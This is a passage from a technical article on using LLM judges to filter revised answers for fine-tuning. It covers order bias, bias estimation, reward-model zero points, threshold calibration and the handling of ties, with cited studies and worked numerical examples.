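| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.0% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |

The abstract gives a hard-pair rate of nearly a quarter for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, but the detailed results give 43.6% for GPT-5 Chat. Twenty graduate students did not do much better, with a rate of 33.2% on a sample of the hard questions. However, different students judged the two orders, so this figure also includes ordinary disagreement between people.

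These models are more than a year old, but newer ones have similar trouble when the answers are nearly identical. For *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) made four versions of each answer in 258 conversations, with the same advertisement in a different place each time. Only the advertisement's position and small details of its wording varied. Eight judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the versions on six questions, such as which read more naturally and which was better overall. A judge was consistent if it chose the same text, or declared a tie again, after the order of the two versions was swapped. The most stable judge was inconsistent in 24.36% of comparisons, and the eight judges averaged 31.40%. The rate was higher when the advertisement had no label (33.87%) than when it was labeled as sponsored (28.93%).

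A revision that only moves a sentence or softens a phrase gives the judge a task similar to the one Ai and colleagues used, which asked about the placement of advertisements. Most revisions also change the content, so the study's rates are a better guide to cosmetic revisions than to substantial ones.

None of these percentages measures the size of the order bias. In the model, an unbiased judge whose calls are independent gives conflicting verdicts on 50% of equally good pairs by chance alone, and adding a bias of 0.4 raises this only to 52%. The contradiction rate does help predict yield, because the both-orders rule can't keep a revision when the verdicts conflict (many pipelines treat such conflicts as ties). To find how the bias shifts verdicts towards or away from revisions, a developer has to count how many of the contradictory pairs each slot won.

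Some changes to the judge reduce contradictions and so recover some of the lost yield. When Feng and colleagues had a judge write its criteria once per question and reuse them for every pair, contradictions fell by 16.1%. They explain the drop by situational preference, their term for a judge changing its standards to suit the answers it is comparing. A panel of three strong judges helped very little, lowering the hard-pair rate from 25.0% for the best member to 24.5%. Having several copies of a model debate the verdict usually made the verdict less stable.

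### Close pairs in a ranking and in a filter

Most contradictions occur on pairs of similar quality, and Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that these do little harm to a ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-probabilities of a verdict for the better answer and a verdict for the worse one differ by exactly |Δ|, the size of the quality gap. On a close pair, both verdicts are almost equally likely, so a reversal is weak evidence against the judge. Each text is also compared many times, so these small errors average out.

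Six small judge models compared pairs of texts drawn from 200 school reading passages, which teachers had compared for difficulty, and pairs drawn from 200 graded student essays. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. On the passages, GPT-5.4 mini chose the same text both times for 66% of the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps in difficulty and for 96% of the quarter with the largest. Gemma 3 4B chose the same text both times for only 22% of all pairs, yet the ranking built from its verdicts had a correlation of 0.68 with the human ranking. GPT-5.4 nano was consistent on 78% of pairs, but its correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.69.

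Across the twelve combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on the pairs with the widest gap correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.90. For the closest pairs, the correlation was 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with only twelve data points.

Part of this reassurance also applies to a revision filter. Accepting a revision that is worse by 0.1 lowers the quality of one training example by 0.1, so each mistake on a close pair does little harm there too. Fine-tuning also uses thousands of examples, and mistakes in opposite directions should partly offset one another in what the model learns.

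A fixed order removes that protection because the mistakes then favour one version. GPT-5.4 mini gave contradictory verdicts on 38% of the closest essay pairs, and 97% of its contradictory verdicts across all essay pairs favoured the second text. If that 97% also holds for the closest pairs, and the model's consistent verdicts split evenly between originals and revisions, it would accept about 68% of close revisions when they are shown second and about 32% when they are shown first. The order would then determine whether most of these training examples were revisions or originals. This would matter even if the two were equally good on average, because revisions tend to share patterns of length, tone and caution, and a model trained on more revisions would pick up more of those patterns.

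The averaging argument also fails for individual examples. Brocai and Becker's judges compared each text with many others, but a filter usually has only one verdict per revision, so no other verdicts can offset an error.

Finally, two answers can be close in wording and far apart in quality. For example, a revision that changes one digit can make a correct solution wrong. Brocai and Becker measured closeness by human ratings, and they note that close pairs become rare in mathematics or programming tasks where the answers are clearly right or wrong and the models differ in skill. Judges contradict themselves less often on pairs with wide gaps, but excluding Gemma 3 4B, the judges in their study still changed their choice on 3% to 16% of the pairs with the largest gaps. These mistakes matter most in a filter, so a developer choosing a judge would learn more from swap tests on revisions known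 to be much better or much worse than their originals than from an overall consistency rate.

### Estimating the bias from a sample

Judging every pair twice doubles the cost of judging. An alternative is to estimate the bias and correct for it statistically, as Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, do for rankings of models. They give each judge its own order term:

log-odds that the judge prefers i to j = sᵢ − sⱼ + a × b

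Here s is the quality the judge sees in each item, and a is +1 if item i comes first and −1 if it comes second. b is now positive if the judge prefers the first slot and negative if it prefers the second. Cai and colleagues prove that the data can separate b from the qualities only if the comparisons form a loop around which the order effects don't cancel. The shortest such loop is one pair judged in both orders.

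If a filter compares each revision with its original only once, and always in the same order, we can't tell from its verdicts whether the judge favours the revision's position or the reviser improves the answers. In a longer chain, also comparing the second revision with the original closes a loop of comparisons. This can help separate the two effects, because the bias enters twice over the two successive steps but only once in the direct comparison.

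A simpler way to close loops is to judge a random sample of pairs in both orders. In the model, among pairs where the same slot wins both times, the ratio of wins for the favoured slot to wins for the other is exp(2b), whatever the quality of the answers. This gives an estimate that needs no special software:

b = ½ × ln(pairs where the favoured slot won twice ÷ pairs where the other slot won twice)

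For GPT-4o mini in the BayesJudge experiment, the counts were 273 and 27, which gives a simple estimate of 1.16. The full statistical method gave 1.14. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the simple estimate is 0.29 and the full method's is 0.22. The two differ more for Claude Haiku 4.5, at 3.3 and 4.7, but one of its counts was a single pair, so the simple estimate is very imprecise.

Swapping the answers in a small share of comparisons can be enough to correct for order bias. Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three benchmarks. In one test with five order-sensitive judges, they swapped the answers in only 5% of comparisons. A method that ignored order became much worse at predicting human preferences, while DIAL, which accounts for order, remained stable.

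However, DIAL corrects the estimated quality of between 5 and 20 models, each of which takes part in many comparisons, whereas a filter has to decide about one revision at a time. If the judge returns only "revision" or "original", the filter can use b to estimate roughly how many acceptances are undeserved, but not which ones. If the judge also reports a probability p that the revision is better, the filter can correct individual verdicts. With the revision in the favoured slot and b expressed as a positive strength, it can keep the revision when ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) exceeds b, which takes only one call to the judge. With probabilities from both orders, the filter doesn't need to estimate b. Zhang and colleagues show that the average of the two log-odds depends only on quality, because the bias is added in one order and subtracted in the other. Keeping revisions whose average is above zero avoids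 the heavy loss of yield under the both-orders rule.

Both kinds of correction assume that b is the same for every pair, or at least for both orders of a pair. An estimate from one dataset may be useless on another. In Brocai and Becker's tests, 97% of GPT-5.4 mini's contradictory verdicts favoured the first text when the texts were reading passages, and 97% favoured the second when they were essays. The bias reversed almost as completely in two of the other judges. Correcting the essay verdicts with the bias measured on passages would have made them worse, so the sample for estimating b has to come from the pipeline's own prompts and revisions.

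Swapping the order also can't remove a bias toward a feature of the answer itself, such as verbosity. Xu, Zeng and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't show whether a judge prefers elaborate answers for their quality or for the elaboration itself, because shifting weight between the two explanations leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. When they gave GPT-4o mini pairs with equal content, it chose the more elaborate version every time. A revision that says the same thing at greater length could therefore win in both orders and pass even the strictest pairwise filter. The researchers propose presenting the same content at two lengths, so that the judge's response to length can be measured separately from its response to quality.

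## Setting and calibrating a fixed score threshold

The threshold rule avoids order bias, but a developer has to choose the threshold, τ. A single value has to work for every prompt, and it can be strict or lenient depending on where the scores come from.

### What τ means for each kind of score

The easiest score to work with is a verifier's, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The only useful threshold is τ = 1, and a pass means the same thing on every prompt.

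He, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Zero*, measured the effect of such a filter on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must reach a target number by doing arithmetic with a given set of numbers. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, critique and rewrite its own solutions, then fine-tuned it on the revisions, with and without the wrong ones. The last column gives pass@1, the share of puzzles the model solves in one attempt.

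| Fine-tuning data | Examples | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.410 |
| All revisions | 6,500 | 0.529 |
| Correct first attempts | 6,200 | 0.552 |
| Correct revisions | 5,900 | 0.630 |

Filtering raised pass@1 from 0.529 to 0.630. Training on unfiltered revisions helped less than training on correct first attempts, but it was still much better than no training.

The filtered set is only 9% smaller than the unfiltered one, which is surprising for a model that solved 41% of the puzzles before training. He and colleagues sampled 16 first attempts per puzzle to find correct ones, and they probably sampled several revisions per puzzle too. If so, other revisions could replace most of those the filter rejected. A pipeline that makes one revision per prompt would produce a much smaller set and perhaps a smaller gain.

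A language model can decide whether a revision passes or fails when no program can check the answer. In *SELF*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) taught Vicuna-7B to criticise and revise using examples written by GPT-4. The model then revised its answers to arithmetic word problems and kept only the revisions it judged good enough. This filter cut the training set from about 4,000 examples to 1,800 and raised the share of correct ones from 29.89% to 44.10%. That implies it kept about two thirds of the correct revisions and a little over a third of the wrong ones.

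After training with the filter, the model solved 27.67% of the GSM8K test problems, compared with 26.90% without it, a difference of about ten problems. Lu and colleagues attribute the small gain to the loss of data, but more than half of the examples that passed the filter were also still wrong.

A rubric grade has more than two levels. The judge reads a description of what each level requires and gives the answer a number, so τ corresponds to one of those descriptions, which a person can read and disagree with. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a separate rubric for every writing request. The model proposes 15 to 20 qualities to judge, merges them into 5 to 8, and describes what each range of marks requires, from clear failure to full satisfaction. The overall score is the fraction of available marks awarded. When it uses the rubrics to guide revision,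 *Writer-R1* accepts a text that scores at least 0.9.

A high total can still include a failing mark on one quality, though. With six qualities marked out of 10, five perfect marks and a 4 also give 54 out of 60, or 0.9. Lowet and Kurzeja set separate minimums for alignment and realism, so a high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other.

A reward model's output, such as 1.3 or −0.4, is the hardest kind of score to interpret. The scale usually has no fixed limits and no description of what each value means, and its zero point is partly an arbitrary result of training.

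### A different zero for every prompt

Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons. Each example has a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and training adjusts the reward r so that the Bradley–Terry probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) is high. As Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, point out, adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, because only differences matter. If both answers in a comparison always belong to the same prompt, the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. Take a second reward model:

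r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

For any two answers to the same prompt, c(x) cancels:

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₀) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)

The two reward models predict the same preferences and fit the training data equally well. But a revision passes under r′ exactly when r(x, y₁) ≥ τ − c(x), so in effect every prompt has its own threshold, which nobody chose. With τ = 1, the two models can make opposite decisions:

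| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Original's reward under r | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Revision's reward under r | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Chance that the revision is preferred, both models | 31% | 75% |
| Decision under r | Keep | Reject |
| c(x) | −1 | +1 |
| Revision's reward under r′ | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Decision under r′ | Reject | Keep |

More comparisons of the same kind would not show which model has the right zero point. In practice, the offsets are unlikely to be arbitrary, because one network scores every prompt and will tend to give similar prompts similar offsets. But this training does not correct an offset that varies with the prompt's topic or length.

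The score-difference rule avoids this problem because c(x) cancels there too. With a Bradley–Terry reward model, its margin also corresponds to a preference probability, so δ = 1 requires a predicted preference of at least 73% for the revision. Someone who has such a model and both answers therefore has good reason to filter by the difference between the answers' rewards, unless the revision has to meet an absolute standard.

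Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model used to choose between answers only has to rank them correctly. A fixed threshold also needs scores with a fixed zero point, and two of their proposals are relevant to that problem.

One option is to compare answers to different prompts, which they see no inherent reason to avoid. Enough of these comparisons would link all the prompts and leave a single constant for the whole dataset, which a developer could absorb into τ. The comparisons may be hard to judge, since it's not obvious how to compare a good poem with a correct sum.

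The other proposal is to train an ordinary classifier that sees one answer at a time and predicts whether it won or lost its comparison. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the winners and losers for each prompt are drawn independently, a suitable score is:

r(x, y) = log(p₊(y | x) ÷ p₋(y | x))

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of drawing y as a winner and as a loser. Under the same assumption, an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of winners and losers would learn this version of r, in which an answer scores zero if it is as likely to have won as lost. This fixes c(x), but only relative to the answers that people compared for that prompt. If those answers were all poor, a poor revision could still score above zero.

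### Giving scores a common standard

A rubric gives scores a shared meaning by describing each level in words, but it doesn't make those levels equally easy to reach for every prompt. Zhao and colleagues note that dividing by the available marks fixes the maximum score "without equalizing difficulty across prompts". For example, a score of 0.9 might be common for a product description but rare for a legal brief.

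A reference answer gives the judge something concrete to measure against. Ye and Ng (2024), in *Self-Judge*, wanted a system that would withhold an answer if its score fell below a threshold. They had a language model grade answers from 1 to 10 against a reference answer from GPT-4, and they also measured how similar the two texts were. The combined score was:

z = α × grade + (1 − α) × similarity

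Ye and Ng had GPT-4, rather than people, label 150 examples and chose the α that agreed best with those labels. They then trained a judge to predict z without seeing the reference, because new prompts don't have one.

Before training the judge, they also spread the scores evenly from 1 to 10, so that each score covered about a tenth of the training answers. A predicted score of 9 or more means an answer would rank in roughly the top fifth of that set. If most of those answers were bad, some bad ones could still score 9 or more.

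Another option is to subtract a baseline for each prompt, such as the average score of several answers to it. Zhao and colleagues do this when training a writing model by reinforcement learning. They score a group of texts for the same request, subtract the group's mean and divide by its spread. Subtracting the mean removes c(x), but the resulting score is a form of gain. It measures whether a text is better than the model's usual attempt, but not whether the usual attempt is any good.

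Some recent judges learn to score single answers from data about pairs. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, train a language model to write a critique of one answer and then a score. For each human comparison, the model scores the preferred answer G times and the rejected answer G times, without ever seeing the two together. The estimated chance that the preferred answer wins is an average over all the pairs of scores:

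P ≈ (1 ÷ G²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ σ(sᵢ − tⱼ)

Here the sᵢ are the scores of the preferred answer and the tⱼ are those of the rejected one. In this version, reinforcement learning rewards each score for how well it separates its answer from the other answer's scores. On average over three benchmarks, the method did 2.8% better than earlier judges that score single answers.

Song and colleagues describe the scores as comparable across candidate sets. This is right for a single prompt, because an answer's score doesn't change when other candidates are added or removed. But training doesn't ensure that scores are comparable across prompts, because the rewards depend only on comparisons between scores for the same prompt. Adding a constant c(x) to every score for prompt x would leave the rewards unchanged. Any common standard across prompts has to come from the scoring instructions and what the model had learned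 beforehand.

Song and colleagues also left out pairs in which people found one answer only slightly better, so the judge's training included few small improvements. The method's main advantage is that it needs fewer judgments, but this matters less for a revision filter, which has only two texts to compare. Comparing 100 candidates with one another takes nearly 5,000 judgments, according to the summary of *IRPM*.

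In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) address the pass mark directly by training a judge, Qwen3-8B, to decide whether a single answer meets a criterion, such as being free of hallucination. They start from single answers labelled as meeting or failing the criterion. For each one, a language model writes a second answer to the same prompt that should get the opposite label and otherwise differ as little as possible. Another model checks the pair in both orders, and the pair is used for training only if both verdicts agree with the labels. The judge trains on the single answers and the pairs together, but in use it sees one answer at a time.

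The table gives the average results on six criteria. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for both labels, and 100 is a perfect score.

| Judge | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no training | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on pairs only | 75.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on single answers only | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on both | 90.4 |
| GPT 5.6, no training | 76.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, no training | 78.6 |

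Training on pairs alone barely helped, as one would expect from the argument about c(x), because the judge learned which answer was better but not where to set the pass threshold. Most of the improvement came from pass-or-fail labels, and the pairs added another 2.5 points. The much larger commercial models did worse than the small trained one. Zangooei and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the threshold a general-purpose model applies and the one a developer intends. The comparison somewhat favours the trained judge, because its test labels came from the same datasets as its training labels.

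These criteria are narrow yes-or-no questions, and a general quality score would be harder to anchor. But the made-up answers resemble successful revisions, since they edit the same text just enough to change its label. A pipeline could collect similar pairs by having people label some originals and their revisions.

### A calibration on 200 revisions

Someone has to check what the scores mean for the pipeline's own revisions, whatever their source. Suppose a judge gives each of 200 randomly sampled revisions a score out of 10, and people independently label each revision as good enough to train on or not. They label 123 as good. The last three columns show the results of setting τ to the score in each row. Precision is the share of kept revisions that are good, and recall is the share of all good revisions that the filter keeps.

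| Score | Revisions | Good | Share good | Kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or below | 40 | 10 | 25% | 200 (no filter) | 62% | 100% |
| 7 | 50 | 25 | 50% | 160 | 71% | 92% |
| 8 | 60 | 42 | 70% | 110 | 80% | 72% |
| 9 | 40 | 36 | 90% | 50 | 92% | 37% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 10 | 100% | 8% |

A developer who looks only at precision may set τ too low, so the share of good revisions at each score is the better guide. At τ = 8, for example, precision is 80%, but lowering the threshold from 9 to 8 adds only the revisions that scored exactly 8, and 30% of those are bad.

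The share of good revisions a score level needs depends on how much harm a bad example does. If one bad example cancels the benefit of k good ones, a score level is worth including when that share is above k ÷ (k + 1). For k = 1 the cutoff is 50%, and the revisions that scored 7 just break even. For k = 2 it is 67%, which suggests τ = 8, and for k = 4 it is 80%, which suggests τ = 9. Nobody knows k in advance, but one way to estimate it is to fine-tune a small model on the set each threshold produces and compare the results.

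A sample of 200 also leaves a lot of uncertainty about precision. At τ = 9, 46 of the 50 kept revisions are good, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 97%. Narrowing it to roughly five points either way would take around 110 kept revisions, which means labelling about 450 in a random sample. It takes fewer labels to oversample revisions with scores near the likely threshold and then weight each score by how often it occurs in the pipeline.

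The overall precision can also hide large differences between kinds of prompt. The 110 revisions kept at τ = 8 might include 70 for easy prompts, of which 63 are good, and 40 for hard prompts, of which only 25 are good. Precision would then be 90% on easy prompts and 63% on hard ones. If the gap is large and there are enough labels, the developer can set a separate τ for each group.

Zhao and colleagues tested how the threshold affects the quality of the final text, although they were revising answers at inference time, not selecting training data. A writing model produced a draft, a judge scored it against the rubric, and the model revised it until the score reached the threshold or five rounds were complete. If no draft reached the threshold, the procedure returned the highest-scoring one. As they raised the threshold from 0.7 to 0.95, scores on WritingBench, a benchmark of 1,000 writing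 requests, generally rose. The effect was clearest for the model LongCat-Flash-Chat, while Kimi-K2's scores changed less at the lower thresholds. Most of the benefit of further rounds came within the first three.

These results don't support a strict threshold for a training filter. In Zhao and colleagues' procedure, a higher threshold makes the model keep working on a text, and every request still gets an answer, whereas in a filter that judges one finished revision, it only removes examples. Raising the threshold from 8 to 9 in the calibration table would remove 18 bad revisions but also 42 good ones.

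### Scores between the whole numbers

On a ten-point scale, τ gives only coarse control over how many revisions are kept. Raising τ from 8 to 9 cuts the number of kept revisions in the example from 110 to 50, and no threshold keeps a number in between, since setting τ at 8.5 has the same effect as setting it at 9.

The judge often has more information than its reported score contains. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score before it writes one down, and the usual practice is to take the most likely score and discard the rest. The alternative is to take the average:

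average score = Σ k × P(score = k)

Suppose the judge gives one revision a 5% chance of a 7, 55% of an 8 and 40% of a 9, and gives another a 10% chance of a 6, 35% of a 7 and 55% of an 8. The most likely score for both is 8, but their average scores are 8.35 and 7.45. A threshold of 8 on the average would keep only the first.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports that the average of a judge's score distribution picked the better of two answers more accurately than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored answers separately and without written reasoning, using the average raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0%. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%. A finer scale is a poor substitute for averaging, since GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often with 99 points than with 9 (20% of pairs compared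 with 17%).

Averaging over the score probabilities helps less if the judge reasons in writing first, because nearly all the probability then usually falls on one number. For GPT-4o, reasoning cut the typical spread of the scores by more than half. When a commercial model's probabilities aren't available, a developer can sample the judgment several times and average the scores, which also captures some of the variation in the reasoning.

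The experiments tested whether the judge ranked two answers correctly, not whether it placed them on the right side of a fixed threshold. The threshold also needs separate calibration for average scores, because a revision can average 10 only if the judge is certain of a 10. Averages therefore tend to fall short of the top of the scale, and a τ of 9 chosen for whole-number scores may be much too strict for them.

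### When to refit the threshold

A new judge needs a new τ, even if the rubric stays the same. Zhao and colleagues had several judges score the same writing models on WritingBench, and the average scores varied widely:

| Judge | Qwen3-4B | Writer-R1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| WritingBench's own scoring model | 0.681 | 0.871 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.523 | 0.747 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.521 | 0.745 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.479 | 0.651 |

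Every judge scored Writer-R1-8B well above Qwen3-4B, but Qwen3-4B's average score from the benchmark's own scoring model was higher than Writer-R1-8B's average from GLM-5.1. A threshold of 0.66 falls between these two averages, so it would accept an average Qwen3-4B text under the first judge and reject an average Writer-R1-8B text under the second. Part of the gap between the judges comes from differences in the scoring procedure, which Zhao and colleagues give as a reason not to compare the absolute scores. An update to a commercial judge could shift scores in the same way without the developer noticing.

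New prompts can change the meaning of τ through c(x) or through difficulty. A new reviser also changes it, even if the judge behaves as before. At τ = 8 in the calibration example, the judge keeps 72% of good revisions and 29% of bad ones. If those rates hold, precision rises from 80% to 91% with a better reviser whose revisions are good 80% of the time, and falls to 63% with one whose revisions are good only 40% of the time. The rates may also worsen over several rounds of training, because a model trained on revisions that a judge scored highly can learn whatever that judge overrates.

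A percentile threshold keeps a fixed share of the revisions, such as the top quarter, so it adapts to some of these changes. In the example, the top quarter is the 50 revisions that scored 9 or 10. If a new version of the judge scored everything one point lower, the top-quarter rule would keep the same 50 revisions, while a fixed τ of 9 would keep only the 10 that used to score 10.

If the reviser gets worse, the fixed threshold is safer. Suppose only 20 revisions now score 9 or 10, and the judge hasn't changed. The fixed threshold keeps those 20. The top-quarter rule still keeps 50, so the other 30 are revisions the developer would have rejected before. If the reviser improves, the top-quarter rule discards good revisions because it keeps only a quarter of them all.

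With a fixed τ, the share of revisions that pass is therefore worth tracking. A sudden change means the judge, the prompts or the reviser has changed, and rescoring a small set of old revisions with known labels helps identify which. If the judge now scores those revisions differently, the developer has to adjust τ. If their scores are the same, the developer needs labels for a sample of the new revisions before deciding whether to adjust it.

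A percentile threshold computed over the whole dataset doesn't correct for c(x), so revisions for prompts with a high constant are still overrepresented among those kept. Ranking revisions within each prompt would remove the constant, but it would require several revisions per prompt and would always keep the best one, even when none is good enough to train on.

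## Ties and near-ties

Many revisions are neither better nor worse than the original. They change a few words, reorder two steps or swap one good example for another. When such revisions are common, how a filter handles them can determine what most of the training set contains.

### Four reasons for a tie

A judge can fail to separate two answers for four reasons. The answers may be equally good, as when a revision of a correct proof only changes "therefore" to "so", and then a tie is the right verdict. The judge may lack the knowledge to detect a real difference, such as a corrected date. The scale may be too coarse to record a difference the judge could detect, so that two answers of slightly different quality both get an 8. Or the judge may pick whichever answer comes second, so that its verdicts contradict each other when the order changes.

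A longer scale doesn't necessarily prevent equal scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Of 7,000 pairs, 59.8% tied when GPT-5 scored the answers separately and 3.9% tied when it judged them together. The reference labels favoured one answer in most of the tied pairs (3,662), and direct comparison produced a winner for 97.9% of these, with 78.5% accuracy.

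Contradictory verdicts are also weak evidence that two answers are equal. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested judges on pairs of search results in which one was always more relevant, and counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed when the results were swapped. These ties made up from about 24% to over 45% of pairs. The judge Gemma picked the more relevant result on 50% of pairs and the less relevant one on 6%, and gave contradictory verdicts on the other 44%.

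How often a judge declares a tie depends heavily on the judge and its prompt. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a set of nearly 14,000 comparisons of arguments. People declared ties in 14% to 18% of them, depending on which quality they were judging. The small model Mistral-7B declared ties in up to 92% when told to reason step by step.

### Which rules have to settle a tie

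The threshold rule doesn't have to settle ties between a revision and the original, because its judge scores the revision without seeing the original. The rule accepts scores of at least τ, so it keeps a revision that scores exactly τ. It also keeps a revision that is only as good as the original, provided the revision's score reaches τ.

The score-difference rule keeps revisions that tie with the original if its margin δ is 0 and rejects them if δ is positive. With whole-number scores, a δ of 0.1 has the same effect as a δ of 1. If 60% of pairs have equal scores, as in Landesberg's test, the choice between a zero and a positive δ determines the outcome for most revisions. Mohsin and colleagues require a strictly higher score, so their filter rejects ties.

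Under the pairwise rule, the developer has to decide whether the judge may declare a tie and what the filter does with one. Under the both-orders rule, ties can arise even if the judge can't declare one, because its two verdicts can conflict.

### Four responses to a tie

When a revision ties with its original, a filter can keep the original, keep the revision, drop the prompt, or force a choice. Suppose a perfect judge compares 1,000 revisions with their originals and finds 300 better, 200 worse and 500 equal. The filter replaces the 200 worse revisions with their originals.

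| Response to a tie | Revisions in the set | Originals in the set | Improvements as a share of revisions | Improvements as a share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the revision | 800 | 200 | 37.5% | 30% |
| Force a random choice | about 550 | about 450 | 55% | 30% |
| Keep the original | 300 | 700 | 100% | 30% |
| Drop the prompt | 300 | 200 | 100% | 60% |

The first three sets have the same average quality, because exchanging an answer for an equally good one doesn't change the average. They differ in how much of the set the reviser wrote, which is 80%, about 55% or 30%. Keeping the original looks much better than keeping the revision if one counts only revisions.

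Dropping tied prompts raises the share of improvements to 60%, but it halves the set and changes which prompts remain. It probably removes prompts that the model already answered too well for revision to improve. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a related pattern in votes by people who asked two models a question and compared the answers. Between 30% and 40% of votes were draws. In a sample of 3,000, draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. If 35% of other prompts tied, about 48% of the easiest would, so dropping ties would keep 65% of the others but only 52% of the easiest. Revisions may follow a different pattern, which is easy to check by comparing the prompts before and after filtering.

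Breaking ties at random favours neither the original nor the revision. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) does this when a judge's verdicts conflict, but it also lets the judge declare no preference, because forcing a choice between two equally correct answers would add noise. A tournament has to break ties because it must end with one winner, but a filter does not have to. If a filter chooses at random, it accepts about half the tied revisions, some of which may be worse in ways the judge missed.

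If the judge reports probabilities, the filter can do better than choosing at random. *TrustJudge* adds up the probability of each outcome (win, loss or tie) across both orders and picks the outcome with the highest total. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, this matched the reference verdict on 81.7% of pairs, compared with 75.7% when contradictory verdicts counted as ties. For the 70B model, the gain was only about one percentage point.

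### When an equal revision does harm

A single revision that is only as good as the original is harmless. If both solve an equation correctly but take the steps in a different order, a model can learn from either. As with close revisions judged in a fixed order, the harm comes from patterns that many revisions share. Suppose every revision ends by advising the reader to consult a professional. In the 1,000-prompt example, that advice would appear in 80% of the training answers if ties went to the revision and in 30% if they went to the original. Even if a judge is right to treat the advice as neutral in each answer, a model that adds it to four answers out of five would be tiresome to use.

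In a tie, there is more reason to keep the original if the model being trained wrote it. Training on the original then mostly reinforces what the model already does, while training on an equally good revision changes the model's style without improving quality. This argument is weaker when the original comes from an existing dataset, as in Refine-n-Judge, because both texts may then differ from the model's own writing.

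Revisions that are only as good as the original teach needless rewording most directly when used to train a corrector, because each pair shows it a good answer and a rewrite that didn't improve it. If the original were used as both the input and the target, the corrector would instead see a good answer left unchanged, which is the kind of example that Welleck and colleagues' corrector lacked.

### The tie parameter as a margin

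The Bradley–Terry model has no place for ties, but statisticians extended it decades ago. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe two versions. In the one that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, the judge can't perceive small differences and declares a tie when the difference it perceives falls below a threshold α. If Δ is again the quality of the revision minus that of the original:

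P(revision wins) = σ(Δ − α)

P(original wins) = σ(−Δ − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(revision wins) − P(original wins)

If the filter rejects ties, it keeps a revision with probability σ(Δ − α). If it keeps ties, the probability is 1 − σ(−Δ − α) = σ(Δ + α). The tie parameter α therefore acts as a margin, which the revision has to win by in the first case and the original in the second. The formulas are the same as for a fixed order with a bias of α, but here the developer chooses which answer benefits by deciding whether to keep ties.

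Chen and colleagues set α to ln 3, about 1.10, so that equally good answers tie half the time. The table applies this value to the earlier example, in which 300 revisions are better by 1, 500 are equal and 200 are worse by 1. The last column gives the average change in quality per prompt when the original replaces a rejected revision.

| Response to a tie | Keeps if better by 1 | Keeps if equal | Keeps if worse by 1 | Revisions kept | Improvements among them | Change in quality |
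|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 48% | 25% | 11% | 289 | 49% | +0.12 |
| Force a random choice | 68% | 50% | 32% | 518 | 40% | +0.14 |
| Keep the revision | 89% | 75% | 52% | 747 | 36% | +0.16 |

With a perfect judge, these three ways of handling ties gave the same average quality. With an imperfect one, keeping tied revisions gives slightly higher average quality, because the ties now include about 125 revisions that improved the answer and 83 that made it worse. If 200 revisions were better and 300 worse, the ranking would reverse: keeping the original would gain 0.06 and keeping the revision 0.02. The best choice for average quality thus depends on whether tied revisions are better than their originals on average. Developers can check this by having people compare a sample of tied revisions with their originals.

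Davidson's 1970 version keeps the ratio of wins to losses at exp(Δ), however often the judge declares ties. A revision that is better by 1 gets 2.7 wins for each loss, the same as without a tie option. Under Rao and Kupper's model with α at ln 3, the ratio rises to 4.4, because ties replace a larger share of the wrong verdicts than of the right ones. Since the two models make different predictions, a developer has to run a test to find out whether a tie option makes the remaining verdicts more accurate.

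Ties also matter when training the judge, though developers often discard them. Chen and colleagues cite the Llama 3 team, which left out pairs of similar responses when training on preferences. In their own experiments they used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers and also yields a reward for each answer. Adding near-equal pairs with one answer labelled the winner made translations and summaries worse. Labelling the same pairs as ties and training with either extended model avoided this decline.

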